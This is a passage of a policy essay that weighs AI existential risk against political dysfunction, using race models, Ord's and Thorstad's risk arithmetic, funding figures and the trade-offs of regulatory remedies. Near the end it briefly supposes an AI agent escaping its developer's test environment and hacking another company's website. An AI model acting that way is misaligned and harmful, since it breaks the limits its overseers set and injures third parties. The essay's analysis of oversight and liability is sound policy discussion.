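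Armstrong and his colleagues were also surprised to find that information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams with *μ* = 1 know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This counts against the hope that rivals will calm down once they know more about each other.

These percentages are not forecasts. No one has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. In the model, each unit of safety also reduces speed by exactly one unit, although some safety work makes a product better. A bank won't buy an agent that ignores instructions, for example. The model has only one race with one winner, so teams can't learn from a rival's accident or catch up afterwards. The teams also know how safe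 they are being, whereas real companies may think they chose a safety level of 0.9 when they chose 0.4.

The model leaves out government, which is its most important omission for this comparison. Suppose a regulator could force every team to choose at least *s* = 0.9. All the teams would slow down equally, so the most capable one would still win, and the chance of disaster would be at most 10%. This may be why some companies ask for rules that they won't adopt alone. In September 2026, several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Kuang reported that Trump, who wants to speed it up because of competition from China, described the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

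The model makes his position easier to understand, but doesn't necessarily justify it. A slowdown that binds only American companies could let a Chinese company win the race, and someone who thinks that would be as bad as a disaster will accept a lot of danger to prevent it. A trustworthy agreement between the two governments would weaken this reason for accepting danger, but governments that are very hostile to each other are the least likely to reach one.

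### Does Covid-19 show that trust saves lives?

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't compare how well-governed and badly governed countries cope with one. A pandemic is a rough substitute. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), a study in The Lancet, examined why infections and deaths varied so much across 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021.

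Before the pandemic, experts scored countries on how well prepared they were, including their laboratories and emergency plans. After adjustments for differences such as climate and population density, those scores had no meaningful association with infection rates, but trust did. Countries had fewer infections where more people said they trusted the government, and especially where more said they trusted each other. Less corrupt countries also had fewer infections. In middle-income and rich countries, trust and low corruption were also associated with higher vaccination rates.

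The researchers estimated that, if the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%. Doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%.

The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". Danes differ from people in low-trust countries in many ways, including income, inequality and the quality of their hospitals, and no statistical adjustment can remove all these differences. Trusting people may also live in places where it is easier to stay at home. The study also covers only the first 21 months. China recorded very few infections in that period by locking down whole cities, which depended at least as much on enforcement as on trust.

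The parallel with AI is closest for misuse. If someone used AI to make a new pathogen, the response would again depend on whether millions of people stayed at home and accepted a vaccine, and distrust would probably lead to more deaths. Distrust would matter much less for loss of control, where the people who have to behave differently are a few thousand engineers and executives. Public trust could even do harm there. Newsom changed course because people stopped believing that the companies had things under control, and a more trusting public might not have pressured him.

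The finding about pandemic preparedness scores may be more useful. The United States had the highest score on one of the main indices before the pandemic, then had one of the worst death tolls of any rich country. A country could likewise have a well-funded AI testing centre and an impressive emergency plan, and still fail because officials ignored the centre and nobody followed the plan.

### Are better-governed countries safer from AI?

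If political dysfunction makes AI dangerous, countries that can pass and carry out laws should have safer AI. The evidence for this is mixed.

The European Union passed the most comprehensive AI law in the world, even though having 27 governments and a parliament of more than 700 members would seem to make gridlock likely. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act requires companies with the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them.

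Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of such models should mostly regulate themselves. Among the companies with most to gain was Mistral, a French start-up whose advisers included a former French digital minister. The binding rules narrowly survived. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed to postpone other parts of the law, on high-risk uses such as hiring, after pressure from industry and Washington. Europe's experience shows that a divided system can adopt safeguards, but not whether they work on American models, because most decisions about how to train those models are made in California.

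China has almost no gridlock, and its government has plenty of capacity. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment first. No American agency has a power that strong. But much of the assessment is about political speech, and a model could pass it and still help someone attack a power grid. A 2024 technical standard puts threats to "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks and tells companies to test whether their models refuse a long list of forbidden questions.

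Authoritarian governments are also good at hiding their mistakes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty against biological weapons four years earlier but was still running a huge weapons programme. Officials blamed tainted meat, and kept to that story until the country collapsed. The state was capable enough to run the programme and conceal it, but nobody could safely report the leak. An AI laboratory under a similar government might have excellent engineers who have no way to warn the public.

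American legislatures have passed some safeguards too. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The bill passed the House 409 to 2. Large technology companies supported it, and the victims were easy to picture, so it is a poor guide to how legislatures will treat a safeguard that would cost the industry billions. A better example came that July, when much of the industry supported a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

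Supporters of the plan tried again in December, but Congress could not agree to include it in the annual defence bill. That deadlock protected the state laws that Bores and his counterparts in California had written. Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an order is weaker than an act of Congress. Slow government can also delay harmful uses of AI. An army that needs ten years to buy a new rifle is unlikely to replace its soldiers with robots quickly, and a police force that can't get its budget approved won't buy facial recognition.

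Gridlock, though, tends to delay the dangers that come from government use of AI but not those that come from companies developing it. The government usually has to do something before it can spy on people with AI or arm a robot, while a company can train a more powerful model unless somebody stops it.

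## How can the two dangers be weighed in one calculation?

If bad politics makes AI more dangerous, part of the risk from AI is also a risk from bad politics. Anyone who compares the two dangers as if they were separate will count that part twice or leave it out. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, has proposed a measure that at least shows the overlap.

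### How much risk does a risk factor add?

Ord compares the total existential risk in the world as it is with the total risk in a world where one factor is at its lowest level and everything else is the same:

contribution of a factor = total risk at its present level − total risk at its lowest level

In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord imagined a button that would rule out war between great powers for the next century. He guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at one in six, so by his guess great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. Asteroids contribute far less. Yet Ord noted that people who worry about existential risk tend to see asteroid researchers as part of their community, but not people who work to ease tensions between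 the United States and China.

The formula also works for AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies Ord's idea to existing AI systems, and its definition of a risk factor includes anything that weakens our ability to respond to a catastrophe. AI can therefore be a danger itself and also make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, more likely.

For AI, the "lowest level" presumably means that nobody builds advanced AI. It is harder to define for politics, since no country has ever been free of political dysfunction. If the lowest level is a world where every government works as well as Denmark's, repairing politics will seem to save less than if the lowest level is perfect government, so the choice of level partly determines the answer.

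Ord's figure for great-power war is a single guess. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh (2022) broke the problem into steps and guessed a probability for each. The estimates include a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster.

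This range is close to Ord's 1.7 points, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model leaves out the effects of tension short of war. Poppinfresh was too uncertain about them to include them. Hostile states cooperate less and hurry to build new weapons, but they may also build better defences and try different policies, so that one mistake doesn't ruin everyone. Tension short of war is also the most direct way politics would affect AI. In the race model, hostility alone makes teams less careful.

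Ord is sceptical of scenarios that combine two disasters, because if two independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. This is a good objection to a scenario that needs both a supervolcano and a pandemic. It is a much weaker objection here, because political dysfunction and increasingly capable AI already exist together.

He also observed that a risk factor matters most when it acts on a large risk. A political failure that made a one-in-10,000 risk ten times worse would add 0.09 percentage points to the total risk, while one that made a 10% risk only a tenth worse would add a full percentage point. So the more dangerous people think AI is, the more reason they have to care about politics.

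### Why does "which is bigger" have no single answer?

The percentages in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. They show the chance of a catastrophe in four possible worlds.

| | No advanced AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good politics | 1% | 4% |
| Bad politics | 3% | 12% |

Suppose we live in the world with both problems, where the risk is 12%. By Ord's formula, AI contributes 9 percentage points, because removing it would cut the risk from 12% to 3%. Political dysfunction contributes 8 points, because removing it would cut the risk from 12% to 4%. These contributions add up to 17 points, although the two problems together raise the risk by only 11 points, from 1% to 12%.

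The sum is too large because it counts 6 points twice. AI alone adds 3 points to the baseline, and bad politics alone adds 2. The other 6 points, called the interaction, appear only when both problems are present, so fixing either problem removes them. That is why the second repair saves so much less than the first. Once the AI problem is fixed, fixing politics saves 2 more points, not the 8 it would have saved if done first. Ord makes the same point about his imaginary buttons, and says that the contributions of different factors don't have to add up to the total.

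AI therefore adds 3 points if politics is good and 9 if it is bad, while bad politics adds 2 points without advanced AI and 8 with it. Two people can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about which is worse. Someone who takes today's governments for granted, and judges corruption by its record before AI, will compare 9 points with 2 and conclude that AI is far worse. Someone who assumes that a decent government could manage AI, and expects AI to magnify corruption, will compare 3 points with 8 and conclude the opposite.

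In this example, AI comes out one point ahead whenever both dangers are treated the same way (9 against 8, or 3 against 2). That gap is the difference between the 4% and 3% in the table. But in real arguments, people seldom treat the dangers alike. Those who warn about AI usually assume governments like the ones we have, while the historical record of bad government comes entirely from a world without advanced AI.

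One way to divide the 11 points is the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. If AI arrives first, it adds 3 points and bad politics then adds 8. If bad politics arrives first, it adds 2 and AI then adds 9. On average AI gets 6 points and politics gets 5, which splits the interaction evenly. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility but a poor guide to action, because no available action removes 6 points. A donor needs to know how far an action would lower the risk from its current level.

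Even the claim that the two dangers compound holds only if risk is measured in percentage points rather than ratios. In the table, bad politics triples the risk with or without advanced AI, and AI quadruples it whether politics is good or bad. Together they multiply the risk by twelve, which is just three times four, so the ratios show no interaction. Percentage points are the better measure here because they correspond to lives. If the catastrophe is extinction, each point means 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, whatever the starting level of risk.

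### What would count as AI causing a catastrophe?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, even before considering AI, because of dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. If one happens, he expects AI to be involved, because it will be "woven into everything that happens in human civilization". He imagines survivors around a fire, still arguing about how much AI had to do with it.

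Aaronson uses Donald Trump's 2016 victory as an example from politics. Trump might have lost without Facebook's recommendation algorithm, which is a kind of AI, but few people would call the algorithm the main reason he won. Aaronson therefore gives a probability of about 2% only for the narrower claim that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction.

Two people who agree about everything that might happen could still give very different probabilities of "AI catastrophe", depending on what they count as one. In the invented example, AI might be involved in all 12 points of risk, because people will use it for everything. But 3 points would remain without AI, so it adds only 9. If politics were good, it would add only 3. The same person could give any of these three answers when asked in a survey how likely AI is to "cause" a catastrophe.

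Ord's formula avoids arguments about what is central because it measures only how far total risk would fall without a given danger. But it creates a different problem for AI. Aaronson thinks AI is about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, and perhaps more likely. If he is right, a world without advanced AI might be no safer than ours. AI's contribution to total risk would then be zero or less, despite a 2% chance that it kills everyone. Nobody makes a similar case for corruption, although gridlock sometimes blocks a bad law.

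### How likely must an AI catastrophe be to outweigh a known political harm?

The simplest common unit is deaths among people now alive. If a political failure kills *D* people and an AI catastrophe would kill *N* people, the expected deaths are equal when the probability of that catastrophe is *D*/*N*. Above that probability, AI is the larger danger by this measure.

Cavalcanti and colleagues project that the end of USAID funding will lead to about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. That is 0.18% of the world's 8 billion people, or about one in 570. If the probability of extinction from AI is higher than that, the expected number of deaths from AI is greater than the number projected from the cuts. The result changes a great deal with the inputs.

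| Political harm | Deaths in the AI catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million deaths, the low end of the projection | 8 billion | 0.11% |
| 14 million deaths, the central projection | 8 billion | 0.18% |
| 22.6 million deaths, from much deeper cuts by many donors | 8 billion | 0.28% |
| 14 million deaths | 800 million | 1.75% |
| 14 million deaths every five years until 2100 | 8 billion | 2.6% |
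| 14 million deaths every five years until 2100 | 800 million | 26% |

The median forecasts from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are both above the break-even for a single round of aid cuts. But the forecasts run to 2100, while the aid-cut projection stops in 2030. If political failures kept causing deaths at the same rate until 2100, the break-even would be 2.6%. AI would then be the greater danger according to the median expert forecast, but not the median superforecaster forecast.

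The date of a catastrophe also matters, because many people alive today will have died of something else by 2080. If only half of today's population were still alive when the catastrophe came, the break-even for a single round of cuts would double to 0.35%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. The ages of the victims matter too. Children make up about a third of the projected deaths from the aid cuts, and each loses more years of life than the average victim of an extinction would. If the victims of the cuts lost 50 years each and the victims of extinction 40, the original break-even of 0.18% would rise to 0.22%.

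These sums are fairly favourable to the view that AI is the greater danger, because they compare all the risk of extinction from AI with one kind of political failure. Adding wars and famines would raise the break-even probability. The sums also attribute to AI alone deaths that better politics might have prevented, so a low break-even isn't a reason to neglect politics. The table does show that the case for worrying about AI doesn't require a high probability of extinction. For someone who puts that probability at 5%, the 14 million figure would have to be nearly 30 times too low for the aid cuts to be worse.

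### What if other risks remain after AI?

Longtermists would also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes even a small cut in the risk enormously valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that this conclusion depends on background risk, the catastrophic risk that remains after one danger is dealt with.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

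*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by one percentage point and leaves later risk alone. If humanity survives the century, it gains *v* for the century itself and then faces the same future as before, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The work raises the chance of getting this by 0.01, so it is worth

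0.01*v*/*r*.

The one-point cut is worth 0.05*v*, or a twentieth of a century, when *r* is 20%, and a full *v*, 20 times as much, when *r* is 1%. At the higher risk, people who escape one catastrophe will probably meet another within a few centuries, so saving them adds less time.

This is awkward for anyone who uses a high estimate of total risk to argue that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important. But a one-point cut may be easier to achieve when there is more risk to remove. If the same effort always removes a tenth of this century's risk, it is worth 0.1*v* at any level of *r*. In that case, a high background risk neither weakens nor strengthens the argument.

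The effect on actual estimates can be large. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworked an earlier calculation about a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version, which assumed a future of a million years, the programme originally cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The cost rose to $7,100 to $20,000 with a total risk of 20% per century, but did not change with a total risk of 1%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

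The *r* in 0.01*v*/*r* is the risk in later centuries, which determines how long humanity lasts after surviving this one. Political dysfunction could keep that risk high. If states still can't agree on inspections in 2150, and regulators still can't refuse a dangerous product, escaping an AI catastrophe in 2030 leaves people exposed to later dangers. If so, political repair and AI safety make each other more valuable. Cutting later risk from 20% to 1% would make each percentage point of AI risk removed today worth 20 times as much.

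Suppose reforms achieved a much smaller cut in risk, from 20% to 19% in every later century. In the same model, this would be worth about 0.21*v*, four times as much as a one-point cut in this century's AI risk. But if the reforms lasted for only the next century, they would be worth 0.04*v*, slightly less than the AI work. So putting politics first for the sake of the far future makes sense only if reforms last for a very long time. The US Constitution, one of the oldest still in force, is less than two and a half centuries old, and its survival hasn't prevented backsliding. Thorstad also doubts that any institution founded today could still be reducing risk in the distant future.

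In reply to the background-risk argument, Ord says that we are living through an unusually dangerous period, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", and that it can last only a few centuries. He thinks humanity will either destroy itself or learn to manage its new powers, which would lower the risk. If the risk falls far enough, surviving this century is worth a great deal after all.

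Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century now and eventually falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 10*v* if the dangerous period ends with this century, about 4*v* if it lasts five centuries and about 0.2*v* if it lasts 20.

Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is likely. *Summary*, Harris's digest of the published version of Thorstad's paper, goes through the usual reasons for expecting one. Settling other planets would protect people from some disasters, but probably not from misaligned AI or bioterrorism. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but nobody knows whether the spending would be enough. Governments might become more patient, but probably not much more patient than their voters. They might also coordinate better,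 but some countries already contain more than 15% of humanity, which limits how much coordination could add to their reasons for acting.

The last objection seems hasty. Large countries often fail to act in their own interests, as the United States did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments might greatly reduce the risk just by doing what is good for their own citizens.

For Ord, the end of the dangerous period depends on politics. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), an interview about his book of the same name, he says getting through this period wouldn't be very hard if humanity could decide as one. But when one country holds back from a dangerous technology, others may go ahead with it. He thinks slowing technology down is hopeless and wants better institutions instead. So the main reply to Thorstad, and with it much of the long-term case for working on AI safety,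 depends on people eventually repairing the institutions that now fail to cooperate.

None of these models can account for the worst political outcome, because they treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow might keep people alive for a million years, perhaps with a very low *r*, but make every century miserable. That misery would lower *v*, which the basic model holds constant.

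### Where would the next unit of effort do more good?

To decide where to send the next million dollars, a donor needs to estimate how much good that money would do against each danger. Knowing the size of a danger, or the value of removing it completely, isn't enough. A common method multiplies a problem's scale (how much harm it does), neglectedness (how little effort it already gets) and tractability (how far more effort would reduce it). Ord adds that opportunities within one cause can differ in value by a factor of 100, so a particular project or a person's skills may matter more than the choice of cause.

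AI safety used to be much more neglected than democratic reform, but the gap has shrunk quickly. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and related training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. All the donors' entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* total about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, including a little double counting.

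Even these totals are too low, because they leave out public funding, which overtook philanthropy in this field around 2023 according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and what AI companies spend on safety.

*The Power of Freedom Philanthropy* (Reynolds and Salas-Castro, 2026) estimates that philanthropy for freedom and democracy comes to about $3.4 billion a year. Reynolds and Salas-Castro run a foundation that supports this work, so they have an interest in showing that it needs more money. Their figure matches the top of the $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion range in Democracy Fund's *Field in Focus*, which estimates what institutional donors in the United States gave in 2021 and 2022. Nobody seems to have published a later count.

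The US government used to spend roughly another $3 billion a year on democracy in other countries. The Trump administration ended most of that in 2025. Youngs and Carothers (2026) report in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have since cut their democracy aid too. Supporting democracy abroad is therefore more neglected than it was two years ago. This aid was never meant to repair the US Congress, though, and no total for democracy spending includes everything spent on courts, auditors and honest administration.

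On these rough figures, private donors spent five or six times as much on democracy as on AI safety in 2025, and less than twice as much in 2026. This reduces the advantage of giving to AI safety, because early money usually achieves more than later money. If each doubling of a budget removes the same fraction of either danger, and we use the 9 and 8 points from the invented example, an extra dollar for AI safety would have done about six times as much good as a dollar for democracy in 2025, but only about twice as much in 2026. Staff are also scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A person may therefore contribute more to AI safety by working on it than by donating to it.

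Tractability can matter more than either of the other two. Suppose that $100 million would remove 1% of a 9-point risk from AI, or 0.1% of an 8-point risk from political dysfunction. The AI work would cut the total risk by 0.09 points and the political work by 0.008, so the AI work would do about 11 times as much good, even though the two risks are nearly the same size. If the political work removed 2% of its risk instead, it would cut the total by 0.16 points, nearly twice as much as the AI work. Nobody knows the true percentages to within a factor of ten.

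Ord hardly tries to estimate them, as four critics complain in *A critique of The Precipice*. He instead uses the rule that, if we have no idea which risks are more tractable, the world should divide its money in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. In the invented example, AI would get 53% and politics 47%. The critics reply that we do have some idea. They suspect that AI risk is harder to reduce than the risk from engineered diseases, because nobody has a precise account of how AI would go wrong, while much of the work on diseases is ordinary engineering and regulation. Political reform, unlike AI, is hard even when people understand the problem very well, as they do with bribery, which they still haven't stopped.

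Broad political work has another disadvantage. Better education, for example, might be what *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor, which makes catastrophe less likely. But millions of people already work on education for other reasons, so one more would add very little. Ord worries that the idea of a risk factor will tempt people to keep doing what they already liked and call it preventing extinction. A general campaign for honest government is much more open to that suspicion than a campaign to give AI regulators engineers and legal powers, which acts directly on the part of the risk that arises only when both problems are present.

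### Which assumptions could reverse the ranking?

Deadlines can reverse the ranking even if everything else stays the same. The political reform saves 0.16 points and the AI project 0.09, but if 60% of the danger will have passed before the reform takes effect, the reform saves only 0.064 points, less than the AI project. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years, though it thinks most of its work would still be worth doing if AI took longer. A political deadline can be a reason to fund political work first. If a governing party is about to take over the electoral commission, a donor might sensibly spend this year's money on stopping it and next year's on AI.

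Unreliable probabilities matter most when an estimate is close to the break-even. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, that estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than 50 before the projected deaths from the aid cuts exceeded the expected deaths from AI. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have to be too high by a factor of only about two, and no forecaster can reliably tell 0.2% from 0.4% for an event that has never happened. The critics of *The Precipice* found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and they disagreed about whether a doubtful estimate is better than none.

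The chance that a donation makes any difference is smaller still. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life, so $1.8 billion would save 360,000 people. To match that, a year of AI safety funding would have to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.0045 percentage points, about one in 22,000. This target looks easy to meet, even counting only people now alive, but nobody could check whether the money had met it. Some philosophers think we should give less weight to very small probabilities, or prefer known odds to unknown ones, and a donor who agrees may reasonably buy the nets. That still wouldn't justify spending the money on political reform, which has no reliable cost per life either.

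People who disagree about future generations can also rank the same two projects in opposite ways. One project might cut the risk of extinction from AI in the next few years by one percentage point, while the other, a lasting political reform, lowers the risk by one point in every century after this one. Someone who thinks we have no duty to bring more happy people into existence would value the AI work at an expected 80 million lives and the reform at nothing, since everyone it would save is still unborn. Someone who counts future people equally and accepts a background risk of 20% would value the reform four times as much as the AI work.

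## Do remedies for one problem make the other worse?

Many remedies for one problem also affect the other, although the calculations so far assume that they don't. A law that lets the president shut down a dangerous AI model could also let the president shut down a model whose maker has criticised the White House. Publishing the most capable models would stop any one group from monopolising them, but terrorists could then download them.

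The fact that a remedy for one problem worsens the other is rarely a reason to do nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law cuts the risk from AI by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of a permanent tyranny by 2. The law is still worth passing, since total risk falls by 1 point. But if a redraft that adds a right of appeal cuts the first risk by 2.5 points and raises the second by only 0.5, total risk falls by 2 points.

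### Who gains power under each safety measure?

A single national AI project would put the most capable systems in the hands of whoever controls the government. It is appealing because it would end the race between domestic companies, and in the race model, teams take more care when there are fewer of them. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme and ask the Department of Energy how to oversee advanced AI. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, notes with approval in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the department could even recommend nationalisation.

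The bill lists civil liberties among the things AI puts at risk, but nationalisation could threaten them too. Anthropic refused a request from the Pentagon, but a government that owned the only laboratory would have no supplier who could refuse. It could also keep the project secret from most of its own officials. Harry Truman, for example, got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb only after he became president.

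Secrecy gives power to the people who hold the secret. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a chatbot helped to plan an attack would help the next attacker. Companies also have to guard their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, since a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards. But officials can also use the classification rules that protect such information to hide a failed safety test. One compromise is to publish that a model failed but show the details only to a committee of Congress, though its members may not be free to tell the public what they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain what he meant, and the public found out from a leak two years later.

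Emergency powers give an advantage to the official who decides what counts as an emergency. Under a bipartisan bill from July, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reasonably objects that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't define the evidence that would justify a shutdown. Declared emergencies can also last a long time. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

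A better law could let a shutdown order take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it. American federal courts already apply that limit to emergency restraining orders that they issue without hearing the other side.

Monitoring computing can be much less intrusive than it sounds. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips in a small number of buildings, and an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's messages. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate calls for proposals on automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware. But as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, so the government will have to watch smaller and smaller computers to get the same protection. A system that began with 50 data centres could end up covering universities and small businesses. Banking rules have expanded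 similarly, and American banks now send the government more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year.

An internationally enforced halt would mostly benefit the countries strong enough to enforce it. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Somebody would have to inspect other countries' data centres and decide how to respond to cheating. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely on the claim that it had banned weapons, which inspectors had not found and which did not exist.

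Countries can inspect each other without a world government. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other, without either gaining authority over the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because a model can be copied onto a disk.

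### Would a vulnerable world need mass surveillance?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for accepting very strong powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

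His main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes scarce material and a large industrial effort, but that is a lucky fact about physics that nobody knew in advance. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

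Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate.
- People have such varied motives that a few of them would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves.

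The first feature matters most for easy nukes. Bostrom imagines removing it with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. The second feature matters more when states themselves are the danger, for example because whichever strikes first will win. Removing it requires global governance strong enough to restrain states.

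Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also accepts that surveillance and global governance could make a worldwide tyranny more likely.

The economist Bryan Caplan had raised that objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that past totalitarian states were unstable partly because freer countries existed alongside them, and that a world government would leave no such countries for comparison. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His argument applies directly to the panopticon, because a government could use a system that stops every would-be bomber to stop every would-be protester too. The governments most willing to build such a system would probably be those with the fewest limits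 on their power.

Preventing a catastrophe takes less surveillance when the dangerous technology depends on scarce materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can watch a few plants and leave everyone else alone. Advanced AI can be controlled in a similar way while training it requires enormous data centres. Once anyone can download a model that can help design a pathogen, preventing misuse would require watching far more people. Someone who fears mass surveillance therefore has a reason to support controls on the largest developers now, while there are few of them.

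### Does fear of extinction lead to overreach?

The UnHerd article *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, by the American political writer Michael Lind (2026), is mostly about how to regulate AI, though its headline makes it an obvious source to cite for the view that remedies for one problem make the other worse. Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. His main reason is that there is no "one" AI. It is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so lawmakers should regulate the uses. He is also sceptical of letting the industry regulate itself, since most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that can't do the public much harm.

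Lind cites an unlikely agreement between President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", but in the post that Lind quotes she also called for pursuing "any new efforts" alongside enforcement, so she was not arguing that existing law is enough.

Regulating by use works well for a program that reads X-rays, but less well for an agent that escapes its developer's test environment and attacks another company's website, because no medical or financial regulator was responsible for it beforehand. Police can investigate afterwards, but most hacking laws require intent, and it may be hard to prove that any person intended the attack. In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, who evidently think existing law leaves a gap, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of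 AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

John Robb, who writes about security and technology, makes the political warning much more directly in *Existential Risk?*, his response to the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. He argues that talk of existential threats after 2001, 2008 and 2020 justified actions that did more harm than the threats themselves, including the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot Act and school closures. He expected the people who control AI to use the same fear to justify "absolute control" of it.

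Robb's examples of Iraq and the Patriot Act show clearly how fear can extend state power. But the decision not to prosecute bankers after the financial crisis, another of his examples, shows the government being too lenient, and people still dispute whether lockdowns did more harm than good. More importantly, leaders can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one, so none of this history shows that AI is safe. To argue that it is, Robb relied on a separate claim that AI systems only simulate intelligence and are "handy tools, not threats", which is much harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

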